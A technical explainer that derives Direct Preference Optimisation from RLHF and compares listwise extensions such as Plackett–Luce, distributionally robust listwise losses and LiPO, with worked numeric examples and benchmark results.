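# Extending Direct Preference Optimisation to rankings and self-play, and how the results compare with RLHF

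## How RLHF works and how DPO shortens it

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that an annotator (a person or a model standing in for one) preferred, and an answer that the annotator rejected. Training makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a shorter way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first fits a separate model that predicts what people prefer, then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards answers with high predicted scores. DPO instead uses a single loss function and no reinforcement learning.

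Researchers have extended DPO in two ways. Some replace the pair of answers with a ranked or grouped list, and others replace the fixed dataset with rounds of training against answers from the model's own earlier versions. Both extensions change particular steps in the derivation of DPO, and most disputes about whether DPO matches RLHF concern assumptions in those steps, so this section starts with the derivation.

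### The starting model and the preference data

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens in an answer y to a prompt x gives the probability of the whole answer, π(y|x). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a situation. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, apply this to language models by treating the prompt plus the tokens so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

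A model trained only on web text continues documents and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush and then continues with executive orders, gambling law and calendar facts. Supervised fine-tuning corrects the worst of this behaviour. The developer collects example prompts with good answers and trains the model to predict those answers token by token, as in the earlier training. The resulting model is both the starting point for preference training and the reference policy π_ref, a fixed model that later training must keep the new model close to.

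Demonstrations give a model answers to imitate, but only preference data shows it that one answer is worse than another. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set the pattern in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hiring about 40 contractors to produce the data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Fine-tuning used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. The contractors also ranked four to nine answers to each of a further 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Two contractors agreed on which answer was better about 73% of the time, so the labels are noisy.

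### Stage one: a reward model

The first stage of RLHF proper turns these comparisons into a number for any answer, its reward r(x,y). The link between rewards and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one answer to another a function of the difference of their rewards:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The model also applies outside language. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind a public leaderboard, uses it to rank chat models from users' votes, and its example notebooks apply the same method to professional basketball.

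To build a reward model, developers usually take the fine-tuned language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it to assign high probability to the recorded preferences by minimising −log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ) averaged over the data, where y_w is the preferred answer (the winner) and y_l the rejected one (the loser). Because this loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the model's predictions, and DPO uses this property.

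When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT's reward model on pairs of answers taken from rankings, shuffling all the pairs into one dataset made the model overfit after a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking share answers and are strongly correlated. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting and reduced computation.

### Stage two: reinforcement learning with a leash

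The second stage looks for the policy that maximises

E( r(x,y) ) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ),

where the first term is the average reward of answers sampled from π. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another: it is the average, over answers sampled from π, of log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ). The coefficient β sets the price of distance. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. The reward model is accurate only on text like the text it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

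Tokens are discrete, so training cannot backpropagate the reward for a finished answer through the sampling that produced it. The usual remedy is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. In each round of PPO for a language model, the current policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training code subtracts the KL penalty. Another network, the value function, predicts the score, and the difference between the actual and predicted scores is called the advantage. Gradient steps then raise the probability of tokens that led to better-than-expected results and lower the probability of the rest. After a few steps, the updated policy writes a new batch of answers and the process repeats.

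Taking several update steps on one batch reduces the sampling needed, but after the first step the policy differs from the one that generated the batch. PPO therefore clips the ratio of new to old token probability, for instance to the range 0.8 to 1.2, so that moving the ratio further in the favoured direction doesn't improve the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor any other penalty. Later algorithms such as GRPO change how the advantage is computed but keep the cycle of sampling, scoring and updating.

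### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from the observation that the second-stage problem has an exact solution on paper. Since the KL term is itself an average over answers from π, both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E( log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ).

Now define a new distribution, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward:

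π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

Here Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The quantity to minimise can be written as KL( π ‖ π_opt ) − log Z(x). Since log Z(x) does not depend on π, only the KL divergence needs to be minimised. It is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π_opt.

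Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the formula gives them weights of 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, which sum to Z = 2.79. Dividing each weight by Z gives optimal probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β to 0.5 changes these to 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, because a smaller penalty for moving away from the reference policy lets the new policy follow the reward more closely.

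For a real model nobody can compute Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ answers of just ten tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by running the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The awkward term β log Z(x) depends on the prompt but is the same for every answer to it. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so when the expression goes into the model the term cancels:

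P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ( β log( π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The reward has vanished from the right-hand side, which now contains only policies. The remaining step is to put the trainable policy π in the place of the unknown π_opt and to choose its parameters so that the recorded preferences are as probable as possible. Writing u(x,y) = β log( π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) for the implicit score of an answer, the DPO loss for one pair is

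L = −log σ( u(x,y_w) − u(x,y_l) ).

This is the reward-model loss from stage one with u in place of r, which explains the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the substitution loses no generality in principle. If the reference policy gives every answer some probability, any reward function has an equivalent of the form u, and the two differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Implicit scores can therefore rank answers to the same prompt but cannot compare answers to different prompts.

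### The gradient, and one pair in numbers

Call the difference u(x,y_w) − u(x,y_l) the margin, m. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m), and the reference policy is fixed, so the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · ( ∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x) ).

A step against this gradient pushes the log-probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor σ(−m) determines how much weight each pair gets. The weight is 0.88 when the implicit scores order the pair wrongly with a margin of −2, and 0.05 when they order it correctly with a margin of 3. Before the first update, the policy and the reference are identical, so every implicit score is zero and every pair has a weight of 1/2. Rafailov and colleagues found the weighting necessary in practice because the model could degenerate without it.

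The table follows an example pair of answers from the start of training to two possible later states, with β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper's experiments. The reference policy gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −36, which makes the rejected answer about 55 times as likely.

| State of the policy | Log-prob. of preferred | Log-prob. of rejected | Implicit scores | Margin | Loss | Weight |
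|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (equal to reference) | −40 | −36 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −38 | −41 | 0.2 and −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Both down | −43 | −46 | −0.3 and −1.0 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

The two later states have the same loss because the loss depends only on the gap, even though in the last row the preferred answer has become less likely than it was at the start. Lambert reports that both probabilities commonly fall, as in the last row, with the rejected answer's falling further, and that the lost probability may go to answers that are not in the data. How much harm this does in practice is not well known.

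If 70% of annotators prefer y_w, the Bradley–Terry model implies a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, and with labels in that proportion the DPO loss is lowest when the margin equals this difference. If a pair has only one label, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

The optimal policy also depends on the reference policy. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the log-probability gap between two answers under the optimal policy π_opt as the gap under the reference policy π_ref plus the reward difference divided by β. In this example the gap is −4 + 8.5 = 4.5, so the preferred answer ends up much more likely than the rejected one. If only 55% of annotators had preferred it, the reward difference would be 0.2 and the gap would be −4 + 2 = −2. The policy that best balances reward against the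 KL penalty would then still produce the rejected answer about seven times as often as the preferred one. RLHF solved perfectly would do the same, because it has the same objective as DPO.

### What the shortcut assumes and what it gives up

The derivation assumes that a reward exists and that it determines preferences through the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model, if people prefer A to B 70% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, they must prefer A to C 84% of the time. The model also requires preferences to be transitive, so no reward function can represent a group whose majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Two-stage RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model makes the same assumption, so the assumption gives neither method an advantage.

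The proof that π_opt is best covers all possible distributions, but a real network can represent only some of them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) examines the case where the network cannot represent π_opt. DPO then fits the nearest reward that the policy class can express, and its result may differ from that of two-stage RLHF. A statistical review that shares its main title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that the relative merits of the two methods depend on how expressive the models are, how much data there is and which assumptions fail.

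Yang and colleagues add a condition on the reference policy. They argue that the equivalence holds only if π_opt itself favours the preferred answer in every pair, which is not true in the 55% case above. Z(x) cancels whether or not the condition holds, but a policy can lower the loss and still assign a higher probability to the rejected answer than to the preferred one.

These assumptions make DPO simpler to run than RLHF. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts four models in memory for classic RLHF and two for DPO. PPO needs the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function. DPO needs only the first two, and a developer can even compute the reference log-probabilities in advance and store them. Lambert attributes DPO's spread to this simplicity. Adoption was slow at first, while practitioners discovered that DPO needed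 unusually low learning rates. Developers then used DPO or its variants to train Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct, Nemotron 4 340B and the Tülu models.

However, dropping the reward model has practical drawbacks. A reward model can score answers that no annotator has seen, and InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. DPO as first proposed cannot use such prompts. It also does not sample from the policy during training, so if the model begins to make an error halfway through, the error goes uncorrected unless the dataset happens to contain it.

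### How researchers score the results

Open-ended questions have no answer key, so most experiments in this field use a strong language model as the judge. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions typical of user requests. The model under test and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the baseline.

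Judges of this kind favour long answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured this bias by prompting the baseline model to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. To correct for length, the paper fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty, then recomputes the win rate with the length difference set to zero. With the same prompts, this length-controlled (LC) win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98. It does not remove the other biases of model judges.

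Arena-Hard uses 500 harder questions, many of them technical, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered from 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. A judge compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline, GPT-4-0314 in the original version, on a five-point scale. It scores each pair twice, with the order swapped, because the order of the answers also affects its verdicts. A Bradley–Terry fit then turns the 1,000 verdicts into a win rate. The harder prompts separate similar models better. The confidence intervals did not overlap for 87% of model pairs, against 23% on MT-Bench, an older test. Both baselines are old models, so win rates are more useful for comparing training methods than for measuring a model's absolute quality.

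Scoring mathematics doesn't require preference judgements. Benchmarks such as GSM8K (school word problems) and MATH (competition problems) come with known answers, so a program can check each final result and calculate the share correct. Such tests also catch damage that a preference score can miss. Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on preferences made their models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, even though people preferred their answers. Mixing some of the original training text back into the training repaired most of the loss.

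### One pair per prompt, one fixed dataset

DPO's loss compares two answers at a time, although annotators often rank more than two. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Using only the best and worst answers discards the middle of the ranking, while using all 36 pairs treats overlapping comparisons as independent evidence. Rafailov and colleagues derived a version of the loss for whole rankings, using the Plackett–Luce model, but Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less than the pairwise one.

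DPO's dataset stays fixed during training. Its answers come from the reference policy at best, and in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation experiment they came from a different model. As training proceeds, the policy moves towards answers that no annotator has compared, and the loss contains no direct information about them. According to Lambert, this reliance on the output of earlier or other models is one of the two main explanations researchers offer for DPO's lower maximum performance relative to online RLHF.

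## Replacing the pair with a full ranking

Extending DPO's derivation to a whole ranking only requires replacing the Bradley–Terry model with one that gives the probability of an ordering. Rafailov and colleagues made this substitution in an appendix to the 2023 DPO paper.

### A ranking as a series of choices

The usual model takes its name from Robin Plackett and R. Duncan Luce, who introduced it independently. The Plackett–Luce model assumes that a person ranks from the top down, picking the best of all K answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on. At each stage the chance of picking an answer is proportional to the exponential of its reward. With the answers numbered from best to worst, the probability of the whole ranking is

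P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = product over k = 1, …, K−1 of exp r(x,y_k) / [ exp r(x,y_k) + … + exp r(x,y_K) ].

The product stops at K−1 because only one answer remains after that. For three answers with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the best answer comes first with probability 7.39/11.11 = 0.67, and the middle one then comes second with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. The correct order therefore has probability 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49.

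DPO replaces the reward with the implicit score plus a term that depends only on the prompt, r(x,y) = u(x,y) + β log Z(x). Every exponential in the formula then carries the same factor, Z(x) to the power β. The factor appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels at each stage, as it did for a single pair. Writing u_k for u(x,y_k) and taking the negative logarithm gives the listwise loss for one ranking:

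L_PL = sum over k = 1, …, K−1 of [ log( exp u_k + … + exp u_K ) − u_k ].

With K = 2, only one term remains, log( exp u₁ + exp u₂ ) − u₁, which equals −log σ(u₁ − u₂), the DPO loss. For longer lists, *C2-DPO* (2025) presents the full loss as K−1 classification problems. In each one, the candidates are the answers still unranked, and the correct label is the one the annotator placed next. *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment* (2026) uses the loss outside text-only chat, to train models on ranked chains of video captions.

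### How hard each answer moves

Let p_k(i) be the probability that the current scores give to choosing answer i at stage k, which is exp u_i divided by the sum of exponentials over the answers still available. Differentiating the loss gives

The gradient of the Plackett–Luce loss is ∇L_PL = −β · sum over i of g_i · ∇log π(y_i|x), where g_i = 1 − [ p₁(i) + p₂(i) + … + p_i(i) ]. Here y_i is the response ranked i-th, and p_k(i) is the model's probability of choosing y_i at step k from the responses ranked k-th or lower.

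Training raises the log-probability of answer i when g_i is positive and lowers it when g_i is negative. The value of g_i is 1, for the stage where the annotator chose answer i, minus the sum of the probabilities that answer i had of being chosen at each stage up to and including that one. At stage K only the last answer is left, so p_K(K) = 1. This cancels the 1, and g_K is minus the sum of the last answer's probabilities at the K−1 earlier stages.

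At the start of training every implicit score is zero, so all the available answers are equally likely at each stage. The table gives the pushes for a ranking of four answers, next to those from summing the ordinary DPO loss over all six pairs. In the pairwise sum each comparison has a weight of 1/2, so an answer's push is half its wins minus half its losses.

| Answer | Choice from four | Choice from three | Choice from two | Plackett–Luce push | Sum over six DPO pairs |
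|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +0.75 | – | – | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| Second | −0.25 | +0.667 | – | +0.417 | +0.5 |
| Third | −0.25 | −0.333 | +0.5 | −0.083 | −0.5 |
| Worst | −0.25 | −0.333 | −0.5 | −1.083 | −1.5 |

A developer can offset the difference in overall size by adjusting the learning rate, so the difference in shape matters more. The pairwise sum is symmetric, while Plackett–Luce pushes the worst answer down 1.44 times as hard as it pushes the best one up and leaves the third answer almost where it was. This is because the best answer takes part in only one choice and can gain at most 1 from it, while the worst takes part in every choice and loses each time. With nine answers, the push is +0.89 on the best and −1.83 on the worst.

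This asymmetry comes from the assumption that people rank from the top down. If the assumption were instead that they pick the worst answer first and work upwards, the same ranking would produce pushes of +1.083, +0.083, −0.417 and −0.75. The asymmetry fades as the scores separate. Once the four implicit scores are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the pushes are +0.36, +0.10, −0.06 and −0.39. With β = 0.1, however, the best and worst scores differ by 3 only when the log-probabilities of those answers have moved 30 apart relative to the reference policy, so much of training may take place while the asymmetry is still large.

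### What a ranking adds

An annotator who ranks K answers reads the prompt once and provides K(K−1)/2 pairwise comparisons. If annotators instead compared four answers as six separate pairs, they would read the prompt six times and twelve answers in total, counting repeats.

The six comparisons in a ranking of four responses carry less information than six independent ones. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of those are consistent orders, and the other 40 contain a cycle. Splitting a ranking into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry to them, as InstructGPT's reward model did, ignores this constraint. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which learns rewards for simulated robots from rankings, says that splitting keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure.

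*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares splitting each ranking into pairs with using the likelihood of the full ranking. It assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true reward, and the full likelihood has a smaller variance when there is a lot of data. With limited data, the paper's guarantee is weaker for the full likelihood and gets worse as lists grow, though Zhu and colleagues think this is because their proof is loose.

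Longer lists also get more weight in a plain sum over pairs, where a prompt with nine ranked answers contributes six times as many terms as a prompt with four. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that InstructGPT averaged the pairs within each prompt to prevent this. The Plackett–Luce loss reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. At the start of training, the loss for K answers is log K!, which is 3.2 for four answers and 12.8 for nine. People are also unreliable at ordering long lists, and Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences over no more than seven options.

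### Near-duplicate answers

The Plackett–Luce model assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two answers stays the same whatever other answers are on offer. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows how this assumption can fail, using three guesses at a person's favourite pet, "dog", "cat" and "feline". Suppose that half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats. Equal rewards correctly predict an even split between "dog" and "cat". If "feline" is added with the same reward as its synonym "cat", the model predicts a third for each answer. But "dog" would still get half of the choices, and "cat" and "feline" would share the other half.

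Plackett–Luce probabilities arise if each person adds a random amount to the reward of each answer, drawn independently from the bell-like Gumbel distribution, and then ranks the answers by their totals. Near-duplicate answers break this independence, because someone who likes "cat" more than average will also like "feline" more than average.

Xu and colleagues examine how this affects training. Suppose that 60% of annotators like two near-duplicate answers and 40% like a third. If annotators choose only their favourite, each duplicate gets 30% of the choices and the third answer gets 40%, so the third answer has the highest fitted reward even though only a minority likes it. Fitting to favourites alone uses only the first stage of the Plackett–Luce likelihood. The table below extends the example to full rankings, assuming that annotators put both duplicates above or both below the third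 answer and order the duplicates at random. Each entry is the fitted model's estimate of the share of people who prefer a given duplicate to the third answer.

| Data used to fit the model | True share 50% | True share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, Bradley–Terry | 50% | 60% |
| First choice only | 33% | 43% |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | 56% | 67% |

Full rankings avoid the reversal but overcorrect. An annotator who likes the duplicates puts the third answer last, which the likelihood counts as two lost choices. An annotator who prefers the third answer puts it first, which counts as only one won choice. Splitting the rankings into pairs recovers the right share in both cases. The statistical advantage that Zhu and colleagues proved for the full likelihood therefore depends on the Plackett–Luce model being correct, and near-duplicates are a common reason it isn't.

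Xu and colleagues also tested first choices on real text. They trained a small reward model on answers to the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", using GPT-4 to simulate annotators. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer over a shorter GPT-3.5 answer about 70% of the time. When each training example held one answer of each kind, the reward model chose the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. When each example held three GPT-4 answers and one GPT-3.5 answer, its accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. The published result covers one arbitrarily chosen prompt, and the experiment included the duplicates on purpose, but a developer who samples several answers from one policy can easily produce similar duplicates. In a simulation by the same researchers, 60% of people preferred one kind of answer, and the starting model gave that kind 80% of the time. After DPO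 training on first choices from sets of more than two answers, the model learned to give the other kind, because the popular answers mostly took first choices from each other.

### Annotators who disagree, and near-ties

A single reward function treats disagreement as noise around one shared order, but people often disagree. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early RLHF paper, had people compare four texts at a time. Its authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They agreed with the hired labellers 38% of the time on the sentiment task and 46% on summaries.

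Some of this is carelessness, but people also want different things. Suppose that 55% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A, so a majority prefers A to B. At the start of training, the average Plackett–Luce push is −0.01 on A, +0.39 on B and −0.38 on C, and the fully fitted model predicts that 68% of people prefer B to A. A model fitted to the same rankings split into pairs still predicts 63%. Without C in the list, both methods would have correctly predicted that 55% prefer A.

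*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) found a reversal of this kind in simulated RLHF. The trained policy almost always produced the majority's favourite when the data contained two options, but almost always produced the other original option when a third was added. A voting rule called the maximal lottery, which uses majority comparisons directly, gave the majority's favourite a probability close to 1 in both cases.

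Whether the reversal is a mistake depends on what the developer wants. In the 55/45 example, nobody ranks B last, while 45% of annotators rank A last, so B is a reasonable compromise. But the developer did not explicitly choose this compromise, and it can change depending on which answers are in the list. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) instead describes the population as a mixture of types, each with its own Plackett–Luce preferences. The listwise DPO loss cannot fit such a mixture, because the policy has only one implicit score for each answer to a prompt.

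Near-ties cause a different problem, because the loss gives every stage the same weight whether the annotator was certain or guessing. If two neighbouring answers are equally good, their order is random. The error would cancel over many annotators, but it remains when each prompt has only one ranking. For four answers at the start of training, swapping the top two changes the push on each of them by 0.33, swapping the middle two changes it by 0.5, and swapping the bottom two changes it by 1. In the pairwise sum, the change is 1 at every position. Plackett–Luce is therefore most sensitive to the order of the two worst answers, where annotators may have the least reason to be careful.

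A larger ranking error affects more answers. If the annotator mistakenly ranks the worst answer first, its push changes from −1.083 to +0.75, and the other three answers each drop one place. The true best answer then gets a push of +0.417, and the true third-best gets −1.083.

### A loss that allows for wrong rankings

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, keep the Plackett–Luce model but stop treating the recorded ranking as certain. They consider every probability distribution over the K! possible rankings that lies within a distance ρ of the recorded ranking, and train the policy against whichever distribution gives the highest average loss.

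The distance is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. The recorded ranking starts with a probability of 1, so the distance to another distribution is simply the probability that this distribution gives to all other rankings. With ρ = 0.05, up to 5% can move elsewhere. The average loss is highest when all of it moves to the single ranking with the largest loss, which gives

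L_robust = (1 − ρ) · L_PL(recorded) + ρ · L_PL(worst) = L_PL(recorded) + ρ · [ L_PL(worst) − L_PL(recorded) ].

The robust loss is thus the ordinary loss plus a correction that is never negative. Sorting the answers by their current implicit scores, lowest first, always gives the worst ranking, so there is no need to check all 362,880 orders of nine answers. The proof works by swapping neighbours in a ranking. If an answer with score a comes directly before one with a lower score b, and R is the sum of the exponentials of the scores of all answers further down, swapping the two changes only one term of the loss, from log( exp b + R ) to log( exp a + R ). Since a is larger than b, the loss rises. Every such swap therefore increases the loss, and no more are possible once the scores are in ascending order.

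When K = 2 and the preferred answer has the higher score, the worst ranking is the reverse of the recorded one. The robust loss is then lowest at a margin of log( (1 − ρ)/ρ ), or 2.9 for ρ = 0.05, whereas the ordinary DPO loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows. Longer lists behave similarly. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the recorded order, a ρ of 0.05 weakens the push on the best answer from +0.36 to +0.24 and on the worst from −0.39 to −0.32.

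However, the correction does not detect bad labels. If the model's current scores exactly reverse the recorded ranking, that ranking is already the worst one under those scores, so the correction is zero and the example keeps its full weight. This is appropriate when the model is wrong, but it also means that the model trains at full weight on a ranking the annotator got wrong.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset with four answers per prompt, after deliberately corrupting the training rankings. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each model's implicit scores reproduced clean rankings left out of training. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

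| Training rankings | DPO on pairs | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 | Robust, ρ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 | 0.340 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 | 0.319 |
| Lower answer moved to first place in 40% | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 | 0.293 |
| Lower answer moved to first place in all | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 | 0.076 |

Near-ties did limited damage even when every ranking contained one, and the robust loss made little difference in that case. Putting the wrong answer first did much more harm. The robust loss clearly helped only when every training ranking had this error, raising the result from 0.103 to 0.146, but most developers would use a far better dataset. On clean rankings it lowered the result by 0.015. Doubling ρ to 0.10 left the model below ordinary Plackett–Luce in all four rows, so the method needs tuning, and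 a developer with noisy data may have no clean rankings to tune it on.

In another experiment, the policy wrote its own candidate answers during training and a fixed reward model ranked them. Without the correction, moving from two candidates to four did not help. GPT-4 judged the 8-billion-parameter model's answers better than the dataset's preferred answers 25.0% of the time with two candidates and 23.8% with four. With the correction (ρ = 0.05), these rates rose to 27.7% and 28.9%. Most of the improvement came from the correction, which also works for pairs, and only about one percentage point came from the longer list.

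Using total variation may limit the method. Under this measure, all wrong rankings are equally far from the recorded one, so swapping two nearly equal answers counts as much as reversing the whole list. The worst case is therefore a complete reversal whenever the scores agree with the annotator, although a real annotator is much more likely to confuse two neighbouring answers. Wu and colleagues leave richer descriptions of ranking errors, and ways of setting ρ automatically, to future work.

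## Other objectives for a list: rank weights, sets and ties

The Plackett–Luce loss needs a complete ranking of the answers and uses no other information about their quality. Real data often contains more or less than this. A reward model's scores also show how far apart the answers are, while a program that checks maths answers only sorts them into right and wrong. Researchers have designed other losses for these cases. These losses differ mainly in how strongly they raise or lower each answer's probability.

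### Early ranking losses

RRHF (Yuan and colleagues, 2023) takes several answers scored by a reward model and compares every pair with a hinge loss, which penalises a pair only while its order is wrong. *LiPO* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2024) likens it to SLiC, which additionally requires a margin. In *LiPO*'s version of SLiC, a pair in which answer i ranks above answer j has the loss max(0, 1 − (u_i − u_j)). The gradient in u_i and u_j has a constant size until the margin u_i − u_j reaches 1, then drops to zero. A badly misordered pair therefore gets the same weight as a nearly correct one, whereas DPO's weight grows with the error.

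PRO, which Song and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on the whole ranking. Liu and colleagues show that its loss amounts to the Plackett–Luce loss, so it is just as sensitive to the order of the worst answers.

Neither method uses the size of the quality differences. Both treat a list with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, although the order of the second list may be mostly noise.

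### LiPO: weighting each pair by a swap

LiPO borrows its loss from learning-to-rank, the field that trains search engines to order results. Search engineers often score an ordering by its discounted cumulative gain (DCG):

DCG = sum over i of G_i / log₂(1 + r_i), where G_i = 2^(ψ_i) − 1.

Here ψ_i is the label of answer i, between 0 and 1, and r_i is its rank when the answers are sorted by the current policy's implicit scores. Good answers add more to the total when they rank near the top. The normalised version, NDCG, divides DCG by the highest value possible for the list, so it equals 1 for a perfect order.

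The DCG changes in jumps when two answers trade places, so it has no useful gradient. LiPO's main variant, LiPO-λ, instead sums the DPO loss over all pairs with different labels and multiplies each term by the amount that swapping the two answers would change the DCG:

L_λ = sum over pairs with ψ_i > ψ_j of Δ_ij · [ −log σ(u_i − u_j) ],

Δ_ij = |G_i − G_j| · | 1/log₂(1 + r_i) − 1/log₂(1 + r_j) |.

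Suppose that the current policy puts the best of four answers in third place:

| Answer | Label ψ | Gain G | Current rank | 1/log₂(1 + rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.866 | 3 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.516 | 1 | 1.000 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.414 | 2 | 0.631 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.072 | 4 | 0.431 |

The DCG is 1.241 and the best possible value is 1.430, so the NDCG is 0.87. The pair A and B has a weight of 0.350 × 0.5 = 0.175, and swapping them would raise the NDCG to 0.99. A and D differ much more in quality, but their weight is only 0.055 because they are next to each other near the bottom of the list.

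The gain also distinguishes the two lists of three labels above. For the same ranks, the top and bottom answers in the first list get about 50 times the weight of those in the second, and tied answers get no weight.

Liu and colleagues sample eight answers per prompt and compare each pair with a reward model. They label each answer with its average probability of winning, so LiPO in effect trains the policy to rank answers by their win rate within the list. The weights are therefore only as accurate as the reward model's probabilities. Human rankings don't include such probabilities, so labels based on them depend on rank alone and again don't show how much better one answer is than another.

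The discount is harder to justify. It suits search results, which people read from the top, but a chatbot's user usually sees one answer. In a list of eight, a given difference in gain counts about 21 times as much between ranks 1 and 2 as between ranks 7 and 8. LiPO therefore gives little weight to the order of the worst answers, to which Plackett–Luce is most sensitive. Its ranks are also arbitrary at the first update, because every implicit score is then zero.

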